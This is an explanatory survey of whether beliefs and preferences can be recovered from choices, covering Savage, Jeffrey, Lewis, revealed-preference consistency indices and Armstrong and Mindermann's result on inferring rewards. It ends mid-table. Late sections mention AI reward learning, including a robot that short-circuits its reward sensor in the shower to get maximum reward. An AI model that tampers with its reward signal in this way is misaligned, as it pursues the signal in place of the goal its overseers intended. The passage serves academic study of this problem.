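Savage seems to avoid Jeffrey's problem, but only because he assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving 10 pounds if it rains and receiving 10 pounds if it stays dry. She may have a credence of 0.5 in rain and value the money equally in either case. Or she may have a credence of 0.8 in rain and value the money at 1 when it rains and 4 when it is dry, perhaps because she would spend it at a fair that closes in wet weather. She would still be indifferent, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4.

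Offering her more bets doesn't help. Suppose doubling an amount of money doubles its value to her, and consider a bet that pays x if it rains and y if it stays dry, in units of 10 pounds. If her credence in rain is 0.5 and she values money equally in both cases, the bet's expected utility is 0.5x + 0.5y. If her credence is 0.8 and money is worth four times as much to her when it stays dry, it is 0.8x + 0.2 × 4y, or 0.8x + 0.8y. Either way, she prefers the bet with the larger x + y. Any other credence strictly between 0 and 1 also fits her choices if the observer adjusts the relative value of money in the two cases to match.

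New evidence doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, if it is equally strong under both. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely to come before rain as before dry weather. A credence of 0.5 in rain rises to 2/3, and a credence of 0.8 rises to 8/9. If she started at 0.5, the bet on rain is now worth 2/3 to her and the bet on dry weather 1/3. If she started at 0.8, they are worth 8/9 and 4/9. In both cases she values the bet on rain twice as much as the bet on dry weather.

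Economists call utilities of this kind state-dependent. Savage's axioms require her to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and she does, since she prefers 10 pounds to nothing whatever the weather. But the axioms can't be used to test whether the strength of this preference is also the same in every state. Savage's method gives 0.5 because it excludes every representation in which the strength varies, so 0.5 may not be her credence.

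Savage could treat "10 pounds on a dry day" and "10 pounds on a wet day" as different consequences. But he also assumes that the agent has preferences among acts that assign consequences to states in every combination, including impossible acts such as one that gives her 10 pounds on a dry day if it rains.

### Other measures of belief and other descriptions of outcomes

Even someone who accepts Savage's condition has to assume that the agent maximises expected utility. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2000) points out that without this assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

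The stroll without an umbrella illustrates this. The woman's credences were 0.7 in dry weather and 0.3 in rain, and going without the umbrella had an expected utility of 7. We can instead measure her confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1, which gives 7.3 for dry weather and 3.7 for rain. These add up to 11, but her confidence that the weather will be one or the other is only 10, so they are not probabilities even after a change of unit. Suppose she also follows a different rule for choosing, in which she subtracts 1 from each degree of confidence, multiplies by the utility, adds up the results and divides by 9. Going without the umbrella still comes to (6.3 × 10 + 2.7 × 0) ÷ 9 = 7, and she makes all the same choices.

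Elliott, in the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, asks whether such alternatives describe different minds or one mind in different notation. The scale from 1 to 10 looks like a change of notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because she is still more confident of dry weather than of rain. The example of the 10 pounds is harder to dismiss as notation, because one explanation makes her more confident of rain than of dry weather and the other doesn't. Zynda's point is a stronger objection to a different claim, that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, this shows that their degrees of belief are probabilities.

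An interpreter also has to decide what counts as the same outcome. In Allais's example, many people take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These choices conflict if winning nothing is the same outcome in both, but not if regret at turning down a sure $2,400 makes it sufficiently worse in the first. Suppose $2,400 has a utility of 1, $2,500 has a utility of 1.04, and winning nothing has a utility of 0 without the regret and −1 with it. The gamble in the first choice is then worth 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.9932, which is less than the certain 1. In the second choice, 0.33 × 1.04 = 0.3432 is more than 0.34, so both choices maximise expected utility.

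This is a believable account of regret, but if interpreters may divide outcomes as finely as they like, the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choice. The stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, has no circular preferences if "stamp A when I could have had B" and "stamp A when I could have had C" are different outcomes. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. The interpreter then needs a view about which preferences are rational before judging whether an agent has satisfied the axioms.

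### What Karl would do on other evidence and with other options

In 1983 Lewis argued that Karl's evidence and behaviour could not fix all his beliefs and desires even if he were an ideal maximiser of expected utility. Elliott works through the argument with numbers in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021). Three possibilities might be alike in everything Karl will ever do or experience and differ only in, say, how many planets circle a star he will never hear of.

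| Number of planets | Credence (reasonable attitudes) | Value (reasonable attitudes) | Credence (twisted attitudes) | Value (twisted attitudes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Two | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Three | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On either set of attitudes, Karl's credences in the three possibilities add up to 0.6, and the average value of the possibilities, weighted by credence, is 7. Each of his options includes all three possibilities or none of them, and so does any evidence he could receive. So nothing he does will show which set of attitudes he has.

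Lewis knew the theorems of Ramsey and Savage, which seem to contradict him. Elliott replies that the theorems begin with a complete preference ranking, and Karl's behaviour never reveals one. Suppose Karl ranks four options 1, 2, 3, 4, and an observer sees him take option 1. To find out whether he prefers 2 to 3, the observer has to consider what Karl would do if he learned only that he would take one of those two. But Karl's evidence consists of sights, sounds and other experiences. If he read a notice that options 1 and 4 were closed, he would also learn that somebody had closed them, and this might change how he felt about 2 and 3. So even an observer who knows what Karl would do on any possible evidence can recover only fragments of the ranking.

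Economists who infer preferences from choices usually ask what the agent would choose from a different set of options. In a real decision, that set is enormous. Someone choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant could also dance or sing instead. Elliott imagines 100 options and asks what Karl would do if only the 83rd and 84th were available. If Karl didn't know the others were gone, he would have no reason to act differently. If he did know, he would have to have changed his beliefs about how the world works, because only very strange circumstances would leave a person with two possible actions. His choice would then show what he would prefer in those circumstances, which may differ from what he prefers now.

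The objection has little force against everyday inferences. When a café runs out of soup and a customer orders salad, her other beliefs hardly change, and Elliott accepts that the economists' method is plausible in such cases. The method runs into trouble when a radical interpreter needs preferences over a very large range of options, most of which the agent would never choose.

Lewis thought of beliefs and desires as inner states, and Elliott considers whether this could narrow the possibilities. If the interpreter could identify Karl's belief state separately from his desire state, and see how each would combine with a different desire or belief state, he might be able to tell the reasonable attitudes in the table from the twisted ones. The reasonable credences combined with the twisted values give an average of 6, while the twisted credences combined with the reasonable values give 4.5.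 But the interpreter still couldn't rule out credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with values of 9, 6 and 3. These are the reasonable attitudes with one planet and three planets swapped, and they behave the same way in every combination.

### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether an interpreter who knows all the physical facts could use some other version of decision theory to work out what an agent, Karla, believes and desires. They assume that there is a fact about what she believes and desires, but argue that every existing theory leaves several interpretations open, demands too much of ordinary people or requires information that the interpreter can't have.

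Jeffrey's theory leaves several interpretations open, as the weather example showed. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karla considers two pieces of good news. One is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London in December. The other is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen in December. She probably thinks one of these more likely than the other, but her preferences alone don't show which. This also affects Davidson's attempt to interpret her language, because he starts from the sentences she holds true. If her credence in a sentence is 0.6 on one representation and 0.4 on another, she may hold it true on the first but not the second.

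Savage's theory closes the gap by requiring Karla to have preferences about constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later reduced the requirement to two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even this is too much. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must rank an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and she may well have no view about it. Elliott is less troubled by constant acts. If only two or three consequences matter to an agent, there may well be a possible act that guarantees each one, even if she can't perform that act in her present circumstances. But such an agent is much simpler than a person, so the objection still applies to Karla.

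Other theorists avoid impossible acts by adding to what the interpreter knows. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions Karla finds more likely, and shows that these facts and her preferences together can fix a single probability function. But her comparative beliefs are part of what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as whether Karla would rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken or that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An observer can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but can't offer a choice that reveals which conditional she would rather have true.

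Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that any decision theory would work, though they don't claim to have shown this. A theory of what it takes to have beliefs must apply to everyone who has them, including people who reason badly. It can therefore impose only weak conditions, which determine only the products of credence and utility.

A defender of Lewis can reply that he never relied on decision theory alone, because his principle of Charity also requires Karla's beliefs to be reasonable given her evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson answer that the interpreter can't apply Charity until he knows how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed before she had it. This would be decisive if he had to settle her preferences before her beliefs, but he could instead compare complete sets of beliefs and desires and look for the one that best satisfies all the principles together. The principles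 may not be strong enough to single out one set. Davidson could also deny that there is always a fact about what an agent believes or desires, though he would have to accept that there may be none about whether Karla thinks snow is more likely in London or in Copenhagen.

### Kanger's objection to Davidson

Davidson's unified theory faces a further difficulty at its first step, where the interpreter has to identify the speaker's words for "and", "or" and "not" from her preferences among sentences alone. Rabinowicz traces three attempts to explain how the interpreter could do this.

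In 1978 Davidson proposed to identify the connective "neither … nor" first. His test assumed that someone who prefers p to q must also prefer not-q to not-p. This holds in general only if p and q are probabilistically independent, and Isaac Levi later proved that we can't tell whether two sentences are independent from preferences of the kind Jeffrey's theory uses.

The next year, in Oslo, Davidson tried "either p or q, but not both". He suggested that if the speaker prefers p to q, this combination should never rank above p or below q. Stig Kanger showed him that it can. To use the numbers from Rabinowicz's counterexample, suppose the speaker will draw one of three equally likely prizes: nothing, worth 0; a book, worth 2; or a lamp, worth 3. Let q mean that she draws nothing or the book, and p that she draws nothing or the lamp. The desirability of q is 1 and that of p is 1.5. Exactly one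 of them is true if she draws the book or the lamp, so the desirability of the combination is 2.5. It ranks above both p and q because it rules out drawing nothing, which each of them allows. An interpreter using Davidson's test would therefore reject "either p or q, but not both" even when it is the right translation.

From 1980 Davidson looked instead for the speaker's phrase for "not both". Rabinowicz found that a phrase meaning "it is impossible that both" could pass this test too. He didn't think this was fatal, since the interpreter could try a translation and abandon it if the speaker's preferences then made no sense. He was more concerned that the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory needs more propositions than any language has sentences. The theorem requires every consistent proposition to have a stronger consistent one, and every infinite set of propositions to have a single proposition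 equivalent to all of them together. No countable set of sentences can meet both conditions. A rough version of the theorem might be enough for Davidson's purposes, but Davidson never tried to prove one.

*Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation* (2014) also treats Davidson's account as a failure and offers a replacement based on Savage's theory. The replacement avoids the shortage of sentences in Jeffrey's theorem, but it brings back the problem of constant acts.

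### Natural properties and reasonable attitudes

Lewis's own remedy was to restrict the beliefs and desires that an interpreter may assign. He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really resemble one another. Being green is fairly natural, unlike being "grue", Nelson Goodman's invented property of being green if first examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. If Karl has seen many green emeralds, all before that date, his experience fits both the belief that all emeralds are green and the belief that they are all grue. Lewis would have the interpreter attribute the belief that they are green, because green is the more natural property.

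This requires an objective ranking of properties, which many philosophers reject. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even with such a ranking, naturalness doesn't help to choose between probability functions. The woman who thinks a storm twice as likely as sunshine has beliefs about the same things as the woman who thinks it half as likely. It is also unclear why a credence of 0.4 in a storm should be more natural than one of 0.2.

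Lewis also wanted interpreters to prefer attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. Elliott notes that he said little about what this required and hardly argued that it would be enough. Robert Williams developed the idea in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2019), partly to answer a puzzle of his own. In the puzzle, an interpretation gives Karl sensible beliefs and desires about everything within a small bubble of space and time around him, but says he thinks that almost nothing happens outside it and doesn't care what does. He can still have coherent credences, update them correctly and maximise expected utility. Because he receives all his evidence and performs all his actions inside the bubble, this interpretation can fit his behaviour as well as the ordinary one.

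Williams answers that an interpreter should treat Karl as substantively rational, not just consistent. This means attributing to him beliefs that his evidence supports and desires that he has reason to have. A man who watches trains arrive every morning has good reason to believe that the towns they come from exist. On the bubble interpretation, Karl ignores that reason, so the ordinary interpretation is better.

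This rules out the bubble, but it makes what Karl believes and wants depend partly on what he has reason to believe and want. A philosopher who hopes to explain minds in physical terms must therefore explain reasons without relying on facts about minds. An interpreter who applies the demand can also misread someone who really is unreasonable, such as a man who knows that distant strangers exist but cares nothing for them. Hattiangadi argued in 2020 that Williams's proposal still leaves an agent's beliefs and desires underdetermined.

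How much the proposal achieves depends on the agent's evidence. Suppose the woman who was offered the 10 pounds has heard a reliable forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain. A reasonable person would then have a credence in rain of about 0.8, so her indifference between the bets shows that the money is worth about four times as much to her on a dry day. If she has heard only vague and conflicting forecasts, credences of 0.5 and 0.8 may both be reasonable. Wanting money for a fair and not caring about fairs are also both reasonable, so the interpreter still can't tell which explanation is right.

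## Measuring preferences from inconsistent choices

Ramsey and Savage imagined an observer who could offer an agent any gamble. Economists usually have only a record of what a shopper bought and what it cost. They can test whether any preference ranking fits the record. If none does, they can measure how far the shopper departed from consistency, but to learn what she prefers they must either accept a partial ranking or assume something about why her choices were inconsistent.

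### The test for consistency

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread. In May an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for 10. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8. In June the prices are swapped. She buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 10, when 2 apples and 4 loaves would have cost 8.

In the theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the one she bought at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals a strict preference, because she could have bought it and had money left for something extra. So this shopper reveals a strict preference for the basket with more bread in May and for the basket with more apples in June.

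The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out conflicts of this kind, including those that run through a longer chain of purchases. If a chain reveals that she likes basket X at least as much as basket Y, GARP requires that X was no cheaper than Y on the day she bought Y.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits it, on the condition that she always wants more of something. (Without the condition the result would be empty, since a person who was indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.) *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies tests of this kind to AI models, explains that the theorem also reduces the question to a finite list of linear inequalities. For every two purchases i and j, there must be utilities U and positive numbers λ such that

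U(j) ≤ U(i) + λ(i) × (cost of basket j at the prices of purchase i − cost of basket i at those prices)

Here λ(i) is what an extra unit of money was worth to her when she made purchase i. For the shopper, the inequalities are

U(June basket) ≤ U(May basket) − 2 × λ(May)

U(May basket) ≤ U(June basket) − 2 × λ(June)

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2 × (λ(May) + λ(June)), which is impossible if both λs are positive, so no utility function fits both purchases.

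### How inconsistent a record is

A shopper can only pass or fail the test, so one who once wasted a penny gets the same result as one who buys at random. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how consistent the choices are. The observer multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a preference as revealed only if the basket the shopper turned down would have fitted within the smaller budget. In the example, the shopper's budget was 10 and the basket she turned down cost 8 each time. With e at 0.9, her budget counts as 9, so she could still have afforded the other basket and the conflict remains. With e at 0.8, her budget counts as 8, exactly the price of the other basket, so she no longer reveals a strict preference in either month and the conflict disappears. Any e above 0.8 brings it back, so her index is 0.8.

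*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets the index as a measure of wasted money. An index of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the shopper could never have bought an equally good basket for less than 80 per cent of what she paid. She may have made only one mistake, and the index doesn't show which purchase it was. If she prefers the basket with more bread, she chose well in May and wasted money in June, when she could have bought that basket for 8. If she prefers the one with more apples, her mistake was in May.

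Houtman and Maks (1985) count purchases instead of money. Their index is the largest share of the recorded purchases that some utility function fits. The observer has to drop one of the shopper's two purchases, so the shopper's score is 0.5.

A third measure, from Echenique, Lee and Shum's *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), is how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. In May he buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8 and sells her 2 apples and 4 loaves from his stock for 10. In June he buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for 8 and sells her 4 apples and 2 loaves for 10. He ends with the same stock he started with and has made 4 out of the 20 she spent, so the money pump index is 0.2.

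The measures give conflicting results once the example changes. A consistent shopper scores 1 on the Afriat and Houtman-Maks indices and 0 on the money pump index.

| Record | Afriat | Houtman-Maks | Money pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| The May and June purchases | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The same, with 23 more purchases that add no conflict | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| The other basket would have cost 9.90 each time | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
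| In May the other basket cost exactly 10; in June she paid 11 for it when the May basket cost 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The last row shows a flaw in Afriat's index that *Revealed Rationality* points out. The record violates GARP, but the slightest cut to the May budget removes the conflict, so the index is still 1. The money pump index is above zero whenever a record violates GARP. However, a large record can contain a vast number of circles, and Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that calculating the average or median over all of them is computationally hard. Afriat's index is quick to compute, which helps to explain its popularity. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes another option, the minimum cost index, which is based on the smallest cost of breaking every circle. For the shopper, this means disregarding one of the two revealed preferences, at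 a cost of 2 out of 20, so the index is 0.1.

Houtman and Maks's measure doesn't need prices, so it applies to the woman who chose salad on three Saturdays and cake on three Tuesdays. The largest consistent part of her record is three choices out of six, which gives a score of 0.5. But the Saturday choices and the Tuesday choices are both consistent sets of three, and they give opposite rankings of salad and cake.

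### The consistency of 1,182 Dutch adults

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used Afriat's index in an experiment with 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that the computer drew at random. For instance, giving up one point in the first account might add two to the second. Participants knew that only one account would pay and that each had an equal chance. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid them 25 cents a point.

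Random budgets make the test demanding because they often cross, while budgets in ordinary life seldom do. For example, a household whose income rises while prices stay the same can't violate GARP, because it could not have afforded this year's purchases last year.

In a 2010 draft, Choi and colleagues report an average index of 0.881, which means that people wasted on average up to about 12 per cent of what they could have earned. About 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency, and about one in ten of all participants had no violations. Low-income participants wasted up to 3.3 percentage points more than high-income ones, and old participants up to 5.1 points more than young ones.

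The index also predicted household wealth outside the experiment. A household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of its finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for income, education and occupation. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait and not just carelessness on the day, but it doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer.

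Echenique and colleagues had found less serious inconsistency in records of household food purchases. Violations were common, but most were worth little money, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. If grocery budgets rarely cross, however, even an irrational shopper would have few chances to make detectably inconsistent choices.

A perfect score is not evidence of good judgement. Someone who always put every point into the first account would score 1, because her choices maximise the number of points in that account. She would score 1 even if the second account sometimes offered twice as many points for the same chance of being paid. People who find the task hard may also adopt a simple rule and follow it consistently, in which case, as Choi and colleagues accept, their choices may not reveal their actual ranking.

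Choi and colleagues list several causes of a low score. People may slip, miscalculate, respond to framing, or simplify a decision that is too complicated for them. What they want may also change with something the observer hasn't recorded, such as the time of day. The shopper with the apples and bread might have misread a price tag in June. She might take a high price as a sign of quality, since in both months she bought more of whichever food cost more. Or she might like bread more in May. Her index is 0.8 in every case, although only misreading the price tag is clearly a mistake.

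### Ranking only what people choose without exception

An observer can get a ranking from an inconsistent record by finding the ranking that conflicts with it least. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester propose a method of this kind in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. If the woman had ordered cake on only one Tuesday out of three, an observer who counted conflicts would conclude that she prefers salad and made one mistake. Like the assumption of random noise, this method fails if her mistakes are systematic.

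In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They take her choices as a guide to her welfare simply because they are her choices, and don't claim that the ranking reveals what she really wants. Where her choices conflict, they accept that the guidance is ambiguous.

The woman can have salad or cake on both days, and she chooses salad on Saturday and cake on Tuesday, so the rule ranks neither above the other. If she would always choose either one over a plate of dry crackers, the rule ranks both above the crackers. A friend who follows the rule therefore knows not to serve her crackers, but not whether to hide the cake menu.

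Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of a choice as a circumstance in which she makes it, not as a feature of the food. If salad chosen three days ahead and salad chosen on the sofa were different options, she would not have reversed her choice, but her choices would be useless to anyone who has to choose for her. Salad chosen by the friend would then be a third option, the only one he could offer, and she has never made a choice about it.

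The rule can handle records that look circular. Suppose a café customer, offered two dishes at a time, chooses soup over pasta, pasta over curry, and curry over soup. When all three are on the menu, she takes soup. The rule ranks soup above pasta and pasta above curry, but it doesn't rank curry above soup, because she took soup from the full menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking is never circular if the record includes a choice from every finite set of options. They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes placing something she chose below something else she could have had.

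The drawback is that a single exception removes a ranking. If she takes soup over curry 999 times and curry once, the rule leaves the two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their ranking can be very sparse when choices conflict badly, and they would let an observer set aside choices that the person made under a misunderstanding of her options. For example, Americans in Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, and the observer need not infer that they prefer to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cited evidence from neuroscience that drug use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when familiar cues are present, and concluded that choices made without the cues are a better guide to what the person prefers.

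With similar evidence about cake, an observer could disregard her Tuesday choices and rank salad higher. But someone else might argue that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close, and disregard her Saturday choices instead. Her choices can't settle which set to count, and asking her beforehand would only add another choice made in advance.

### Adding a theory of attention

Bernheim and Rangel's rule goes wrong if a person fails to notice some of her options. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives an example with four products, which might be breakfast cereals. A customer likes granola best, then oats, then muesli, then bran. She visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts bran and muesli there whenever it has them. Oats and bran come in boxes too big to share an aisle, so she never sees oats when bran is in stock. Granola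 goes there only if there is room after the shop has placed everything else.

She never buys oats when bran is in stock, and she does buy bran when oats are in stock. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks bran above oats, the reverse of her preference. If they knew that she hadn't seen the oats, they could exclude those choices, but that would leave no direct choice between oats and bran. An observer could in principle treat each choice as one made from only the products she saw, but Bernheim and Rangel doubt that anyone can usually find out which products those were.

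Masatlioglu and colleagues instead assume that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. They also assume that she has a stable ranking of the options and picks the best one she notices. Suppose she picks x when y is available, but picks something else when only y is removed. Removing y must have changed which other options she noticed, so she had noticed y. She still picked x, so she prefers x to y.

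This is enough to correct the mistake about the cereals. With all four in stock, the customer buys muesli. When the bran sells out, oats move into the first aisle and she buys oats. Her choice changed when the bran disappeared, so she prefers muesli to bran. When the muesli sells out too, granola moves in and she buys granola, so she prefers oats to muesli, and therefore to bran. The observer can infer this from her purchases without knowing how the shop arranges its aisles.

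The method recovers preferences only where choices shift in this way. If a person's choices are consistent, she may be picking her favourite every time, or she may notice only the option she picks, so the observer learns nothing about her ranking. Economists who infer preferences from consistent choices avoid this problem only by assuming that people notice every option.

Even an inconsistent record of choices may leave much of a person's preference ranking undetermined. The café customer chooses soup from the full menu but curry when pasta is removed, so she prefers soup to pasta. But curry could be her favourite, if she overlooks it whenever pasta is on the menu, or her least favourite, if she overlooks soup when only soup and curry are available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts curry below pasta, which is wrong if curry is her favourite.

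### Opposite advice from the same record

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that a policymaker who faces inconsistent choices should use a model of how people choose. But different models may fit the choices equally well. Suppose an employee chooses between health insurance plans as follows.

| Plans on offer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
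| A and C | A |
| B and C | B |
| A, B and C | C |

Under Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumption, C is her favourite. Removing A from the full list changes her choice from C to B, so she had noticed A and preferred C. Removing B changes her choice from C to A, so she also prefers C to B. They suggest this could happen if C is hard to find and she searches for it only when she sees both A and B and can't easily decide between them.

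Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017), in *When more is less*, study a different kind of limited attention, in which too many options can leave a person worse off. They assume that anything a person notices among many options she also notices when there are fewer. She picked C from the full list, so she noticed it there and must also notice it when only one other plan is available. Since she chooses A over C and B over C, C is the plan she likes least. She picked it from the full list because she overlooked A and B, perhaps because C had the biggest advertisement.

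An employer who accepts the first assumption should enrol her in C, while one who accepts the second should take C off the list. Both assumptions fit all four choices and plausibly describe how people shop. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks A above B and leaves C unranked, which avoids the risk of bad advice about C but gives the employer no guidance on it.

An observer could try to rule out both accounts by assuming that she always notices at least two plans. Her choices from pairs would show that she ranks A above B and B above C, so she could not have picked C from the full list. Since she did pick C, either the assumption is false or she has no stable ranking.

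Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest looking for evidence besides choices, such as eye movements or records of which web pages a person opened. If the employee read about all three plans before she took C, overlooking A and B doesn't explain her choice. Similar evidence would help with the woman and her cake. She may forget on Tuesday that there is salad in the fridge, or she may never pass the cake counter on Saturday, and these explanations support opposite rankings of cake and salad. If she moves the salad aside to reach the milk and orders cake anyway, she hasn't overlooked the salad, but we still can't tell whether she gave in to temptation or prefers cake.

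## Why simplicity cannot separate preferences from irrationality

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would not tell an observer what the woman with the salad prefers. They prove that, among the combinations of preferences and errors that fit her behaviour, some absurd ones are almost as simple as any can be. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible ones are more complicated.

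### Every reward function fits every policy

A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Rewards run from −1 to 1 and can depend on the situation as well as the action, so cake may be worth more on the sofa than in the shop. The observer already knows the whole policy, including how the woman would answer questions, so watching or questioning her further can't help him.

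Suppose that salad is worth 1 to her and cake 0.6, wherever she is. Her planner adds 0.5 to cake when she is on the sofa, then picks the food with the higher number. So she buys salad in the shop, where cake scores 0.6, but orders cake on the sofa, where it scores 1.1. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Many people would judge that she prefers salad and gives in to temptation, so let this be the reasonable pair.

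Every other reward function also fits her policy. For any reward function R, let p be a planner that returns her policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. So she may value salad at −1, or care only about dry crackers, and have a planner that ignores this and makes her buy salad and order cake.

The observer would learn much more if he knew the planner. If he knew that it adds 0.5 to the value of cake on the sofa, and that salad is worth 1, he could infer that cake is worth between 0.5 and 1, and so that she prefers salad, but he still couldn't find cake's exact value. Engineers have the same trouble with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how much ambiguity remains under each of the usual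 models of how agents choose. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is far worse, because the observer can't tell even whether she prefers salad or cake.

An observer who reasons with probabilities meets the same obstacle. To judge how well a reward function explains her policy, he would have to calculate

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. He can't do so until he has decided how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

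*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a parallel result about the comparisons that people make when they train AI assistants. In its model, the log-odds that a rater picks answer i over answer j are

β × (v(i) − v(j)) + η

Here v is how good she would judge an answer to be on reflection, β is how much attention she pays to the difference in v between two answers, and η is a default pull towards one of them. Suppose she picks a long answer over a short one 73 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1. If β is 1, she may think the long answer is better by 1 and have no default pull, or she may think it is worse by 1 and have a default pull of 2 towards long answers. Both explanations predict 73 per cent, so more comparisons or a larger model won't show which is right.

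### How badly a helper can do

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem to show that a helper who doesn't know the woman's reward function can't find a course of action that is guaranteed not to go badly wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for robots whose sensors may report false rewards. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy would have earned. If a robot knows nothing about how its sensor distorts rewards, the worst-case regret of any policy it follows is at least half of the largest regret possible.

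Suppose a robot serves ten dinners, each either salad or cake. In the first possible world, salad is worth 1, cake is worth 0 and the sensor is accurate. In the second, cake is worth 1, salad is worth 0 and the sensor reverses the rewards. The robot receives the same signals in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it serves salad seven times, it earns 7 in the first world and 3 in the second. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible total of 10, is therefore 3 in the first world and 7 in the second. However it divides the dinners, its two regrets add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5.

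The general proof pairs every reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over t steps, let M be the highest total available under R, m the lowest, and G what the robot earns. Under 1 − R the highest total available is t − m, and the robot earns t − G. So

regret under R = M − G

regret under 1 − R = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible under R, so the greater of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the world in which M − m is greatest gives the theorem.

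Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Without some assumption about how the sensor fails, the robot has no more reason to suspect that the shower reward is false, and bake cakes instead, than to suspect that the reward for cakes is false and the shower reward genuine.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, an unknown planner distorts the evidence about what someone wants, much as a faulty sensor distorts the evidence about rewards. In a report published by NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer of the submitted paper complained that the theorem was not new and urged them to put more weight on their result about simplicity. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches a similar bound without a sensor or planner. Suppose a robot can move between two places, only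 one of which has any value, and it doesn't know which. In the worst case, it can do no better than alternate between them and lose half the value it could have obtained.

The bound describes the worst case, so it is less worrying if the worst case is unlikely. It ignores how probable each reward function is, so one on which the woman hates all food counts as much as one on which she likes salad. A helper with good reason to think some reward functions more probable than others could do much better on average, and Occam's razor might provide that reason.

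### Four more explanations of the salad and the cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward function that an observer can construct for any policy. The indifferent planner follows the policy whatever the rewards are, and is paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the agent does. The observer can also reverse the signs in the reasonable pair to get a flipped pair with the opposite preferences.

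| Pair | Rewards in the shop | Rewards on the sofa | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Salad 1, cake 0.6 | Salad 1, cake 0.6 | Adds 0.5 to cake on the sofa, then takes the higher number |
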